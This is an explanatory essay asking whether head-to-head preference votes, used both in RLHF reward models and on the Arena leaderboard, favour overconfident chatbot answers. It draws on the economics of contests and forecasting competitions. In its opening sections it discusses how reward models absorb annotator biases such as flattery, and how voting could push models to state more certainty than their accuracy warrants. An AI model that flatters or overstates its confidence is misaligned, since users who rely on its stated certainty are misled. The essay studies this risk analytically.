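# Do head-to-head preference contests select for overconfident AI answers?

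## How pairwise comparisons train and rank AI models, and what overconfidence means

Developers train many language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on head-to-head comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A large public website ranks models by the same kind of vote. Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Myanmar?" One model answers, "The capital of Myanmar is Yangon." The other answers, "I'm not completely sure, but I think it's Naypyidaw." The hedged answer is right, because the government moved there from Yangon in the mid-2000s. But a voter who doesn't know that and can't check can judge the answers only by how they read.

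If voters in that position tend to pick the flat answer, and their votes feed into training and rankings, the process may favour models that sound more certain than they should. Economists who study contests have a broader reason to expect something like this, because when a prize goes to whoever beats a rival, contestants can do well by taking risks or overstating what they know. Whether that reasoning applies to language models depends on how developers and websites collect and use comparisons.

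### How people compare answers

A head-to-head, or pairwise, comparison records which of two answers a judge prefers. In pointwise scoring, the judge instead gives a single answer a mark, such as four out of five, without seeing a rival. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons for the voting site they had built because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one marking scheme consistently.

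Later data from the same site support them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters' standards for an acceptable answer shifted without a matching change in their preferences between the two answers they saw.

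Voters on the site had four buttons: left is better, right is better, tie, and both are bad. Of 1.8 million votes cast from May 2023 to August 2024, Chen and colleagues found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". Draws have more to do with the prompt than with how evenly matched the models are. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the chance of a draw was more than a third higher on very easy prompts and on prompts with a fully objective answer, plausibly because both models then give the same reply.

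A tie is the sensible vote for someone who can't tell whether Yangon or Naypyidaw is right, but not every system allows one. Annotators who compare answers for training often use a graded scale. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers then usually reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected". The public site has also moved slightly in this direction. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has since May 2026 counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It discards the comparisons that users skip, so each of these votes is a preference for A or B.

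Lambert also points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative, and sometimes both are wrong. In mathematics, where a program can check the result, developers can build pairs with a correct winner and an incorrect loser. For most conversation, the record of a comparison doesn't show whether either answer was correct.

### From votes to scores

To turn a pile of wins and losses into scores, both reward models and public rankings rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, the Bradley–Terry model gives

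P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Each side's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each side a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring side 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely.

Public rankings convert the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, where the odds of winning are 10 raised to the power of the rating gap divided by 400. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means about a 64% chance. The basic formula does not allow for draws. Tang and colleagues describe the usual workaround, which counts a draw as both a win and a loss and so pulls the two ratings together.

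The formula builds in strong assumptions. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C about 78% of the time (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025, *Preference learning made easy*). Real preferences can break this pattern by forming a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. In the classic example, three groups of voters rank the options so that one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*).

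A more important limit for the question of overconfidence is that each contestant gets only one number. In *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with his book, Lambert lists honesty, helpfulness, tone, format, length and the annotator's own taste among the things that number has to combine. If an answer wins because it sounds sure, its score rises as much as if it had won because it was right.

### How comparisons train a model

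The training method that made comparisons central is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In outline it works like this:

1. Developers fine-tune a language model on example conversations, so that it answers prompts instead of merely continuing text.
2. The model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and a person marks the better answer in each pair. An AI judge, meaning another language model, can do this job too.
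3. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a single answer and returns a score.
4. The language model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the language model can move from where it started.

The third step uses the Bradley–Terry formula. For each recorded comparison, the reward model's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the winner. If it starts by scoring the two Myanmar answers equally, that probability is 0.5 and the penalty is 0.69. If the annotator picked Yangon, training pushes Yangon's score up and Naypyidaw's down, because the penalty depends on which answer the annotator picked and not on which city is the capital. Once Yangon's score is 2 higher than Naypyidaw's, the penalty has shrunk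 to 0.13.

One bad label among many thousands does little harm, but a consistent pattern of bad labels does more because the reward model can learn it and apply it to answers no annotator saw. Lambert names preferences for long answers, certain formatting habits and flattery as biases that pass from annotators into finished models in this way. An unwarranted preference for confident wording could do the same, and the fourth step could amplify it, because the algorithm pushes the model towards whatever scores highest.

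In that fourth step, the reward model scores each answer by itself. But Zhang and Ranganath show that standard RLHF still amounts to maximising a transformed win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Comparisons are only one part of how developers train current models. Where a program can check an answer, as with a maths result or code that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer. Questions like the one about Myanmar fit neither case well, because they have right answers but often come up in open conversation, where nobody checks them. Outsiders also do not know how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from AI judges.

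### How an arena ranks models

The best-known public arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It took the name LMArena when it became a company (McKay, *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*). In January 2026, when it claimed more than 5 million monthly users, it shortened its name to Arena.

A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the names. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes and gives each score a margin of error. It lists an AI model once that model has at least 1,000 votes. It can also apply style control, a statistical adjustment for length and formatting.

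The gaps between leading models are small. LMArena's ranking code, *Arena-Rank*, came with a sample table of ten leading models, based on votes released in July 2025. First and tenth place were 63 points apart, so on the Elo scale the top model should beat the tenth about 59% of the time. Fourth to seventh place were within 5 points of one another. Winning two more of every hundred votes against evenly matched opponents adds about 14 points, enough to lift the ninth model in that table past the fourth. A habit of wording could therefore change the order by swaying only a few voters, although differences this small are often within the margin of error.

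Arena's votes can also affect which models people use. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows developers to enter several unreleased versions of a model under code names and see the results privately before choosing what to release. Arena also shares some user feedback with developers.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A speaker is well calibrated when their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence are true. Overconfidence means expressing more certainty than one's accuracy warrants. The invented figures below are for a model that answers 300 questions and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage.

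| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Excess confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% | none |
| 70% | 100 | 63 | 63% | 7 points |
| 90% | 100 | 72 | 72% | 18 points |

This model is well calibrated when its stated confidence is 50%, but badly overconfident when it is nearly certain. In the bottom row, it got 28 answers wrong, while a perfectly calibrated model would have got about 10 wrong at that level of confidence. The 18 extra errors show overconfidence. A single mistake can't, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure.

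Psychologists have used "overconfidence" more loosely. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy separated three meanings: overestimating one's own performance, wrongly believing oneself better than others, and being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. The first and third are the same when a person states a probability of being right on a single question, and that is the sense that matters for chatbot answers. Moore and Healy also found that people tend to overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones. If language models behave at all similarly, a test of only hard questions will make them look more overconfident than they are in everyday use.

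Overconfidence is different from assertiveness, which is a confident manner of wording. "The capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw" is assertive and correct. A model that talks this way only when it is nearly always right is not overconfident, and it is more useful than one that hedges everything. A flat sentence doesn't state a probability, so anyone measuring a chatbot's calibration has to get one another way, such as by asking the model how sure it is.

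Overconfidence is also different from simply being wrong. A model that gets half its answers wrong, and gives every answer a 50% chance of being right, is a poor source of facts but is very well calibrated.

Variance, meaning how widely a model's results spread around their average, has no necessary link with confidence. One model might write answers worth six out of ten every time, while another alternates between two and ten. Their averages are equal, and the erratic model could still state accurately how likely its answers are to be good. The difference matters because much of the economic theory of contests is about variance, and a result about risk-taking can't be applied to overconfidence without further argument.

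### How a contest could favour overconfidence

Economists have studied risk-taking more than any other way that contests might favor overconfidence. A contest rewards finishing ahead by any margin, so a contestant who would normally lose may win more often by making its results more erratic. A model takes that kind of gamble when it gives an exact date where "in the 1840s" would have been safe. The answer is overconfident only if the model states the date as though it were certain.

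Judges may also take confidence as a sign of quality. The voter who picks Yangon because the answer sounds knowledgeable is making this inference, which isn't foolish, since confident people often do know more. This involves no strategy, and it may not require a contest, because a judge who marks answers one at a time could make the same mistake.

Head-to-head contests can also discourage abstention, where a model declines to answer. With a voter who can't check facts and wants some answer, "I don't know" always loses. Guessing can score better even with a careful voter. Suppose a voter checks everything, prefers a right answer to "I don't know" and "I don't know" to a wrong answer, and calls a tie when both answers are right or both are wrong. A tie counts as half a win. A model that would guess right 30% of the time faces a rival that always answers and is right 80% of the time. If the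 model abstains, it wins only when the rival is wrong, so it scores 20%. If it guesses, it scores 25%. Under these rules, guessing is better whenever the two models' chances of being right add up to more than 100%, so strong rivals encourage guessing. A guess labeled as a guess is not overconfident, but the label loses votes if voters also mark down hedges.

Head-to-head contests systematically select for overconfidence only if three conditions hold. First, confident wording must win more votes than the accuracy of the answers justifies, which researchers can establish only by comparing answers that are right equally often. Second, the head-to-head format must cause that advantage or at least pass it on. If the same judges favour confident wording just as strongly when they mark answers singly, switching to single marks would not reduce the bias, even though comparisons would still be carrying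 it into reward models and rankings. Third, the advantage must survive the rest of a model's training, including the parts that reward checkable answers, and leave trained or top-ranked models with a wider gap between confidence and accuracy than they would otherwise have had. Each condition needs separate evidence, because voters can favour confident answers without any effect on the finished models, and a model can be badly calibrated for reasons unrelated to comparisons.

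## Economic models of contests: when risk-taking and overconfident contestants win

Firms often cannot measure how much an executive contributes, but they can usually tell which of two executives did better. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) modeled a firm that pays by rank alone, with a fixed prize for the winner and a smaller one for the loser. Much of the later economics of contests builds on their model.

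In it, each worker's output is an average level, which the worker can raise at a cost, plus luck. A beats B when A's lead in average output is larger than B's lead in luck. A's chance of winning therefore depends only on the difference between the two averages, as it does in the Bradley–Terry model, and on how widely luck varies. Each worker adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

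marginal cost of effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g(0)

Here g(0) measures how likely two equal workers are to finish almost level, which is the only case where a little extra effort can change the result. If each worker's luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then g(0) = 1/(2σ√π), so doubling σ halves the reward for effort.

Lazear and Rosen modeled workers competing for fixed prizes, where the margin of victory earns nothing. They showed that, with the right prizes, workers who are indifferent to risk put in the same effort as they would if the firm paid them for each unit of output. The workers could choose how hard to try but not how widely their results varied, an assumption that appears only in a footnote. Later economists dropped this assumption and reached quite different conclusions.

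### Why risk helps underdogs, and almost anyone in a large field

Suppose A's results follow a normal distribution with average *a* and standard deviation s_A, and B's have average *b* and standard deviation s_B. The gap between them is also normal, with average *a* − *b* and a variance equal to the sum of the two variances. So

P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A's own spread appears only in the denominator. Widening it pulls A's chance of winning towards 50%, which helps an underdog, hurts a favourite and makes no difference between equals.

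A large field works differently. If A faces ten rivals who each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then

P(A comes first) = ∫ Φ(a + s_A·z)¹⁰ φ(z) dz

where φ is the standard normal density. In words, take each result A might get, find the chance that all ten rivals fall below it, and average over A's possible results. The table shows A's chance of coming first, before and after A doubles its standard deviation from 1 to 2.

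| A's average | One rival, before | One rival, after | Ten rivals, before | Ten rivals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 behind | 36% | 41% | 4% | 16% |
| Level | 50% | 50% | 9% | 23% |
| 0.5 ahead | 64% | 59% | 19% | 31% |

Against ten rivals, even the favourite gains from taking risks. The highest of ten standard normal results averages about 1.5, so a contestant whose average result is 0.5 above each rival's will still trail the top-scoring rival by about 1 on average.

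A fixed bar can produce this effect without a rival. Suppose a contestant wins a bonus for clearing a bar set half a standard deviation above their average. Doubling the standard deviation raises their chance of clearing it from 31% to 40%. Lazear and Rosen noted that a fixed standard can give the same incentive for effort as an opponent. In both cases the reward jumps at a threshold, and a contestant who expects to fall short loses little by taking a risk. Pay that rises steadily with output gives a contestant who is indifferent to risk no reason to make their output more variable.

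### When every contestant can gamble

The table assumes that A's rivals don't respond. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let both workers in Lazear and Rosen's model choose their spread as well as their effort. In the only equilibrium, where neither worker would want to change their choices alone, both take excessive risk and make little effort. When results vary more, a little extra work is less likely to decide the contest, so both can ease off without falling behind. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the worker with the most moderate output.

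Risk can also make a contest worse at finding the best contestant. Hvide and Kristiansen (2000) pointed out in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests* that if performance is normally distributed and contestants can widen their spread without limit or penalty, the weakest can turn the contest into a lottery. They thought this unrealistic and studied a simpler case in which contestants either play safe or gamble. Playing safe gives a weak contestant a fairly low score and a strong one a fairly high score. Gambling gives either the top score or the bottom one, and strong contestants who gamble reach the top more often than weak ones.

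In a hypothetical example, improving the pool of contestants makes a strong winner less likely. Suppose a gamble succeeds 30% of the time for weak contestants and 40% for strong ones, and two contestants are drawn at random from a pool in which 35% are strong. A weak contestant who plays safe can win only by meeting another weak one and winning the tie-break, which happens 32.5% of the time. Gambling against an opponent who plays safe wins 30% of the time, so everyone plays safe, and the winner is strong in 58% of contests. If the share of strong contestants rises to 45%, a weak contestant who plays safe would win only 27.5% of the time. Weak contestants therefore start to gamble, and the winner is strong in only 55% of contests.

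Adding contestants can also make a contest worse at selecting strong ones. Hvide and Kristiansen proved that a strong contestant may be less likely to win when there are three contestants than when there are two, and that even a contest with infinitely many contestants can select worse than a contest with two.

The normal distribution makes good and bad surprises equally likely, so it also rules out one useful kind of gamble. Suppose a rival always scores exactly 1, while A also averages 1 but can take any fair gamble that never scores below zero. If A accepts a 1-in-11 chance of scoring 0 in return for scoring 1.1 the rest of the time, A's average is still 1, but A wins 91% of duels. Risk can therefore help a contestant beat an equal rival when it brings frequent small wins in exchange for a rare large loss.

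The rival can gamble too. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) traces a family of models of this situation to Christian Seel and Philipp Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2013). Each contestant watches a randomly moving quantity, such as the value of a portfolio, and decides when to stop. The highest final value wins. Deciding when to stop is mathematically equivalent to choosing a gamble.

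In one example, two contestants each start with a value of 1, which has no tendency to rise or fall, and must stop if it hits zero. In equilibrium, each contestant's final value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Finishing at *q* then wins with probability *q*/2, so every fair gamble within that range wins half the time and neither contestant can do better by switching. With eleven contestants and a single prize, final values range from 0 to 11, and about half the contestants finish with roughly 1% of their starting value or less. Nutz and Zhang (2022) extended this work to contests with a reward for every rank and asked how an organiser should divide the money.

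### How an overconfident manager wins promotion

Contestants in all these models know their own odds, but chief executives often seem not to. By one measure, from Malmendier and Tate, about 40% of chief executives of companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500 index are overconfident. *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests* (Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, 2026) cites this figure as a puzzle for economists to explain.

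*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) gives the best-known explanation based on risk. More than two managers compete to become chief executive, and each chooses how much risk to take in a project. The board sees the projects' results but not the risks taken. Good results usually indicate ability, so the board promotes the manager whose results imply the most ability. An overconfident manager underestimates a project's risk and so unintentionally takes more risk than a rational manager would.

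This manager gets more very good results and more very bad ones. The very good results win the promotion, and the very bad ones do little harm to the manager's chances because second place misses the promotion just as last place does. In the table above, a contestant who is no better than ten rivals but has twice their spread comes first 23% of the time instead of 9%. The board ranks the results correctly, but it can't tell how much of a very good result came from luck.

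The explanation depends on the number of managers and on whether the board can observe how much risk they take. With two equally able managers and symmetric luck, the overconfident one would gain no advantage from taking more risk. If the board could observe the risk, it could allow for it when judging the results.

In Goel and Thakor's model, moderate overconfidence can raise the value of a firm whose chief executive dislikes risk, because it offsets excess caution, so the board is not simply making a mistake. But the benefit is limited, because overconfident chief executives invest too little in gathering information and sometimes make investments that destroy value. The board fires chief executives who are excessively overconfident or excessively timid.

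Goel and Thakor's managers are too certain how their projects will turn out, which is close to the kind of overconfidence that matters for a chatbot's answers. Someone who instead overrates their own ability may behave in the opposite way. In *Less Risk, More Effort*, Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025) modelled a duel between two equally able players who each believe they are better than the other. Each player first chooses low or high risk, then sees the other's choice and decides how hard to work.

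Two rational players would both choose high risk, as in Hvide's model, but overconfidence can make high risk look worse. In terms of the table, a player who is level but imagines a lead of 0.5 thinks that doubling the spread would cut the chance of winning from 64% to 59%, when it would actually stay at 50%. If the imagined lead is large enough, both players choose low risk. If it is small, saving effort matters more and both still choose high risk. Jacober and Santos-Pinto found that overconfidence can also reduce risk-taking when only one player is overconfident and when the two differ in ability. So a contest that rewards risk doesn't always reward overconfidence, even if a particular model clearly links the two.

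### What people do in contests

Real contestants follow the theory only loosely. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews earlier evidence that contestants who are behind take more risk. Less able chicken farmers choose methods with more variable results, and mutual fund managers whose returns lag halfway through the year tend to make their portfolios riskier. But another study of fund managers found that the leaders took more risk than those who were behind.

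Laboratory results are similarly mixed. Nieken (2010) found that participants made less effort when luck mattered more, as theory predicts, but did not choose the maximum risk that theory also predicts. Vandegrift and Brown (2003) found that less able participants preferred risky strategies, though only when the task was simple. In an experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017), taking no risk was always at least as good as any other strategy. Participants took risks anyway, and took more when they had more rivals or learned how much the previous winner had earned.

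Brookins and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to the choice between checking an answer and guessing. Participants saw 15 face-down cards, each equally likely to be red or green, and predicted which colour was in the majority. They could turn over some cards first, but this left them fewer resources for other predictions. Some participants earned money for their own score and others for beating their peers.

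Competition was associated with more checking than ordinary pay when participants had no information about how others were doing, but with less checking when they learned about their peers' strategies or scores. Among those competing, seeing both strategies and scores reduced checking, while seeing only one made little difference. A head-to-head prize alone was therefore not enough to make people careless. They may also have needed to see others succeed with less evidence.

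### Overconfident contestants may try harder

Overconfidence can also help people win contests by making them work harder. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2023), in *Overconfidence and Gender Equality in the Labor Market*, modelled two workers competing for one promotion. Both draw their ability from the same distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, but one believes his comes from a better distribution, which averages about 0.67 in the worked example.

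Output in the first job depends on effort multiplied by ability, so a worker who overrates his ability also overrates what extra effort will achieve, and works harder. The work builds skills, and the firm promotes whichever worker will be more productive in the new job. In the example, the overconfident worker wins 53.2% of the time, although he thinks his chance is 69.8%. His extra skills let him win with slightly less ability, so his average ability when he wins is 0.656, compared with 0.677 for the other worker when that worker wins.

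Unlike Goel and Thakor's board, this firm doesn't confuse luck with ability. Overconfident winners are slightly more productive on average, at 1.305 against 1.294, because their skills more than make up for their lower ability. An overconfident worker is more likely to win because he performs better. When Bastani and colleagues reduced the skill gained from effort to a quarter of its original level, his chance of promotion fell to 51.1%. He was then worse off than if he had judged himself correctly, because the burden of the extra effort outweighed its benefits.

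This explanation has fairly narrow conditions. Santos-Pinto (2022), in *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?*, put one overconfident worker against a rival with accurate beliefs. The overconfident worker thinks that each unit of effort produces λ units of output, with λ greater than 1, when it really produces one. To him, the reward for a little more effort looks like

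λ × g(λ × own effort − rival's effort) × value of winning

A slightly higher λ raises the first term, so he works harder and wins more often than his rival. But g is largest when the contest looks close and shrinks as his imagined lead grows. If λ is large, he thinks he has almost won and eases off, so his rival becomes more likely to win. If overconfidence instead adds a fixed amount to his expected output, without making effort look more productive, it only reduces his effort, so even slight overconfidence makes him less likely to win.

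Santos-Pinto and Sekeris extended the argument to contests with a semifinal and a final. A newcomer faces three opponents of known ability, but nobody knows the newcomer's ability, including him. If he probably isn't very good, a newcomer who judges his odds of being good accurately puts less effort into the semifinal than his opponent does, because he has little hope of winning the final. A sufficiently overconfident newcomer may put in more effort than his opponent. Winning then makes him even more overconfident, because he takes an unlikely success as strong evidence of talent. If he was probably very good to begin with, winning reduces his overconfidence, because his belief has little room to rise while the accurate estimate catches up.

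Whether the newcomer also outworks his opponent in the final depends on how one-sided he thinks it will be. Effort helps most when opponents are evenly matched, and in this model a contest is equally lopsided whether a contestant is twice or half as able as his opponent. Suppose the newcomer's ability is either 0.5 or 1.5 and his opponent's is 1. An ability of 1.5 makes the contest closer, so he works harder if he overestimates the chance that he has it. If the possibilities are 0.5 and 3, the same mistake leads him to work less, because an ability of 3 makes the contest more lopsided.

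Santos-Pinto and Sekeris proved that overconfidence raises the newcomer's real chance of winning the whole contest when his two possible abilities multiply to exactly 1, and their simulations gave the same result over a wider range. An earlier model by Chen and Santos-Pinto (2025), in which everyone's ability is known, was less favourable to overconfidence. The overconfident player always tried less hard than a rational rival in the final, and tried harder in the first round only if confidence was moderate and the gap between prizes was large.

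### Overconfidence can raise output as well as inequality

Overconfident people may also win because they don't give up. In Howes and colleagues' model, a large population of entrepreneurs search for ideas. Each search moves at random with no upward trend, but every entrepreneur believes hers has one. She can stop at any time and keep her best idea, and she cares about both its quality and her rank. She gives up when her search has fallen far enough below its best point.

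An optimist puts up with a larger fall before quitting, so she searches longer and finds better ideas. When everyone becomes more optimistic, results improve throughout the population, but most at the top, which raises both output and inequality.

Overconfidence raises search costs as well as output, which is easiest to see when entrepreneurs don't care about rank. An entrepreneur who stops once the search has fallen by *d* finds ideas worth *d* on average, with a standard deviation of *d*. The time she spends grows with the square of *d*, so if optimism doubles *d*, average output and its spread double but search costs quadruple. Search costs use up half the value of what she finds if her beliefs are accurate, and all of it if optimism doubles *d*. The result that overconfidence is productive therefore holds for output before search costs, and the entrepreneurs may end up no better off than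 if they had never searched.

Howes and colleagues also compared countries. Across 46 of them, those with a larger share of entrepreneurs had more inequality. In a separate comparison of 50 countries, the strongest predictor of entrepreneurship was the share of people who said they had the ability to start a business. General willingness to take risks predicted almost nothing in the 33 countries with data on it. These are only correlations, and the surveys don't show whether the people who believed in their ability were wrong.

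## Forecasting contests: why competing forecasters exaggerate

In the contests described so far, overconfidence mattered because it changed how hard people worked or how much risk they took. In a forecasting contest, each contestant submits their confidence directly, as the probability of an event, and whoever comes closest to what happens wins.

Without a prize for winning, organisers can make honesty pay. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. The best-known example, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, uses squared errors:

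score = 1 − (report − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% and reports *q* expects to score

0.7 × [1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.3 × [1 − q²] = 0.79 − (q − 0.7)²

Any departure from 70%, in either direction, lowers the expected score. Saying 80% costs 0.01, and saying 100% costs 0.09.

### A duel on a single question

Now suppose two forecasters both believe 70%, and a single prize goes to the one with the higher score. A coin toss breaks ties. The table shows how one forecaster does against a rival who honestly says 70%.

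| Report | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 50% |
| 71% | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 70% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 70% |

Saying 71% instead of 70% hardly changes a forecaster's score, but it lets them win whenever the event happens. The rival can reply with 72%, and both keep going higher until they reach 100%. Each then wins half the time, and a forecaster who went lower would win only if the event didn't happen, which is 30% of the time. Whatever the rival says, no other report does better than 100%. The same is true for any shared belief above 50%, so forecasters who believe 51% end up saying 100%, just like those who believe 99%.

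Both forecasters may hold perfectly calibrated beliefs and still report 100% for events that happen only 70% of the time. They exaggerate even though the judge knows the outcome and scores both forecasts correctly, because the prize depends only on who scores higher. When the event doesn't happen, a report of 100% scores 0.51 less than a report of 70%, but a forecaster who loses by 0.51 is no worse off than one who loses by 0.01.

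A forecaster can gain by exaggerating even when her opponent holds a different belief. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and faces an opponent who believes and reports 90%. By her own estimate, she has a 20% chance of winning if she reports 80% and an 80% chance if she reports anything above 90%.

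They also quote Andrew Landgraf, who planned this way and won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. He modelled each team's chances and what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five places, which carried prizes.

### When forecasters care about accuracy too

Most forecasters want both to be accurate and to win. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled two forecasters who predict the same event. Each has noisy information about the event and receives a mixture of two rewards, a payment from a proper scoring rule and a bonus for doing better than the other. The bonus can be money or the satisfaction of winning. Lichtendahl and Winkler worked out the best reply to an honest rival and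 the equilibrium when both forecasters are competitive. They found that a competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%.

Suppose that in the 70% duel, each forecaster's reward is a weighted average of the score and a prize worth 1 for winning. When both say 100%, a forecaster who switches to 70% gains 0.09 in expected score but cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Both saying 100% therefore remains an equilibrium as long as winning carries at least 31% of the weight.

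Lichtendahl and Winkler pointed out that exaggeration can make well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, and can make readers who take their reports at face value overconfident. A reader who understands the incentives can correct for them. In *Why Gurus Go to Extremes*, LeCompte therefore advises investors to shift experts' stated probabilities towards 50%. But this correction works only if reports still vary with belief. If every forecaster who thinks an event is more than 50% likely reports 100%, no adjustment can recover their individual beliefs.

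### More rivals can push forecasts to both extremes

With three contestants, an honest forecaster may have no chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true probability of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't, so Alice can't win, although she is by far the best forecaster. If she said 0% or 100% instead, she would win half the time.

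Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games*, showed that when enough competing forecasters share a belief, they all say either 0% or 100%, in proportions that roughly match the belief. If 100 forecasters all believe 70%, about 70 of them say 100% and about 30 say 0%, which gives each a 1% chance of winning. Those 30 claim to be certain of an outcome they think unlikely because, if it happens, they would share the win with fewer rivals.

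Forecasters in small contests lean further towards the more likely outcome. If three forecasters each believe an event is 70% likely, they will all forecast 100%, since each then wins a third of the time and would win only 30% of the time by switching to 0%. With four forecasters, one would do better to switch to 0%, winning 30% of the time instead of 25%. In a large contest, we can learn almost nothing about how likely the event was from the winner's forecast, although we can learn a good deal from all the forecasts together.

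### Professional forecasters: standing out or playing safe

Economists and financial analysts usually forecast a number, such as next year's growth, instead of a probability. They know the public consensus and have some private information. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) asked how much weight these forecasters give to each.

Suppose the consensus is 2% growth, a forecaster's own information points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is 3%, halfway between them. In a contest with very many forecasters, where the closest forecast wins the prize, the forecaster does better to go higher. Going slightly above 3% barely reduces the chance of being right, because the bell curve of likely growth rates is flat at its 3% peak. But it noticeably reduces the number of rivals who would also be right, because most of them stay near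 the consensus.

In equilibrium, all forecasters give their own information more weight than they honestly should:

weight on own information = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

Here τ is the precision of the private information (one divided by its variance) and ν is the precision of the public information. When the two precisions are equal, the weight is 62% instead of 50%, and the forecast becomes 3.24%. An honest forecaster would say 3.24% only if they thought their information was about 1.6 times as precise as it really is, so to an observer the strategy looks just like overconfidence.

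Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. Suppose there is no contest, but clients judge how good a forecaster's information is by comparing each forecast with the result. If they assume forecasts are honest, they will infer from a forecast of 3% that the forecaster's private information pointed to 4%. The forecaster expects the result to be nearer 3%, and so forecasts 2.5% to make clients think the information pointed to 3%.

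This caution stops working once clients expect it. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, in equilibrium, forecasters give vaguer forecasts rather than biased ones, for example predicting only whether growth will be high or low. The result also assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who do know have a reason to exaggerate, because well-informed people's forecasts stray further from the consensus. If clients commit in advance to judging forecasters by the size of their errors, forecasters do best by giving their honest forecasts.

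The evidence they cite favours the contest model. Zitzewitz found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, as did Bernhardt and colleagues. This is what would happen if forecasters overweighted their own information. But forecasters who sincerely overrated that information would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that they were exaggerating on purpose. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) later combined reputation, competition and bias in a single model that researchers can fit to data.

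### Luck can beat accuracy even when everyone is honest

A contest can also pick a poor winner even when no contestant is acting strategically. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who each answered 100 questions, with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. A contestant with a typical error of 10 points stated a probability 10 points too high or too low, at random, on each question.

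The contestant most likely to win ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won. But the same scoring worked well when only two contestants competed. Over 100 questions, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time.

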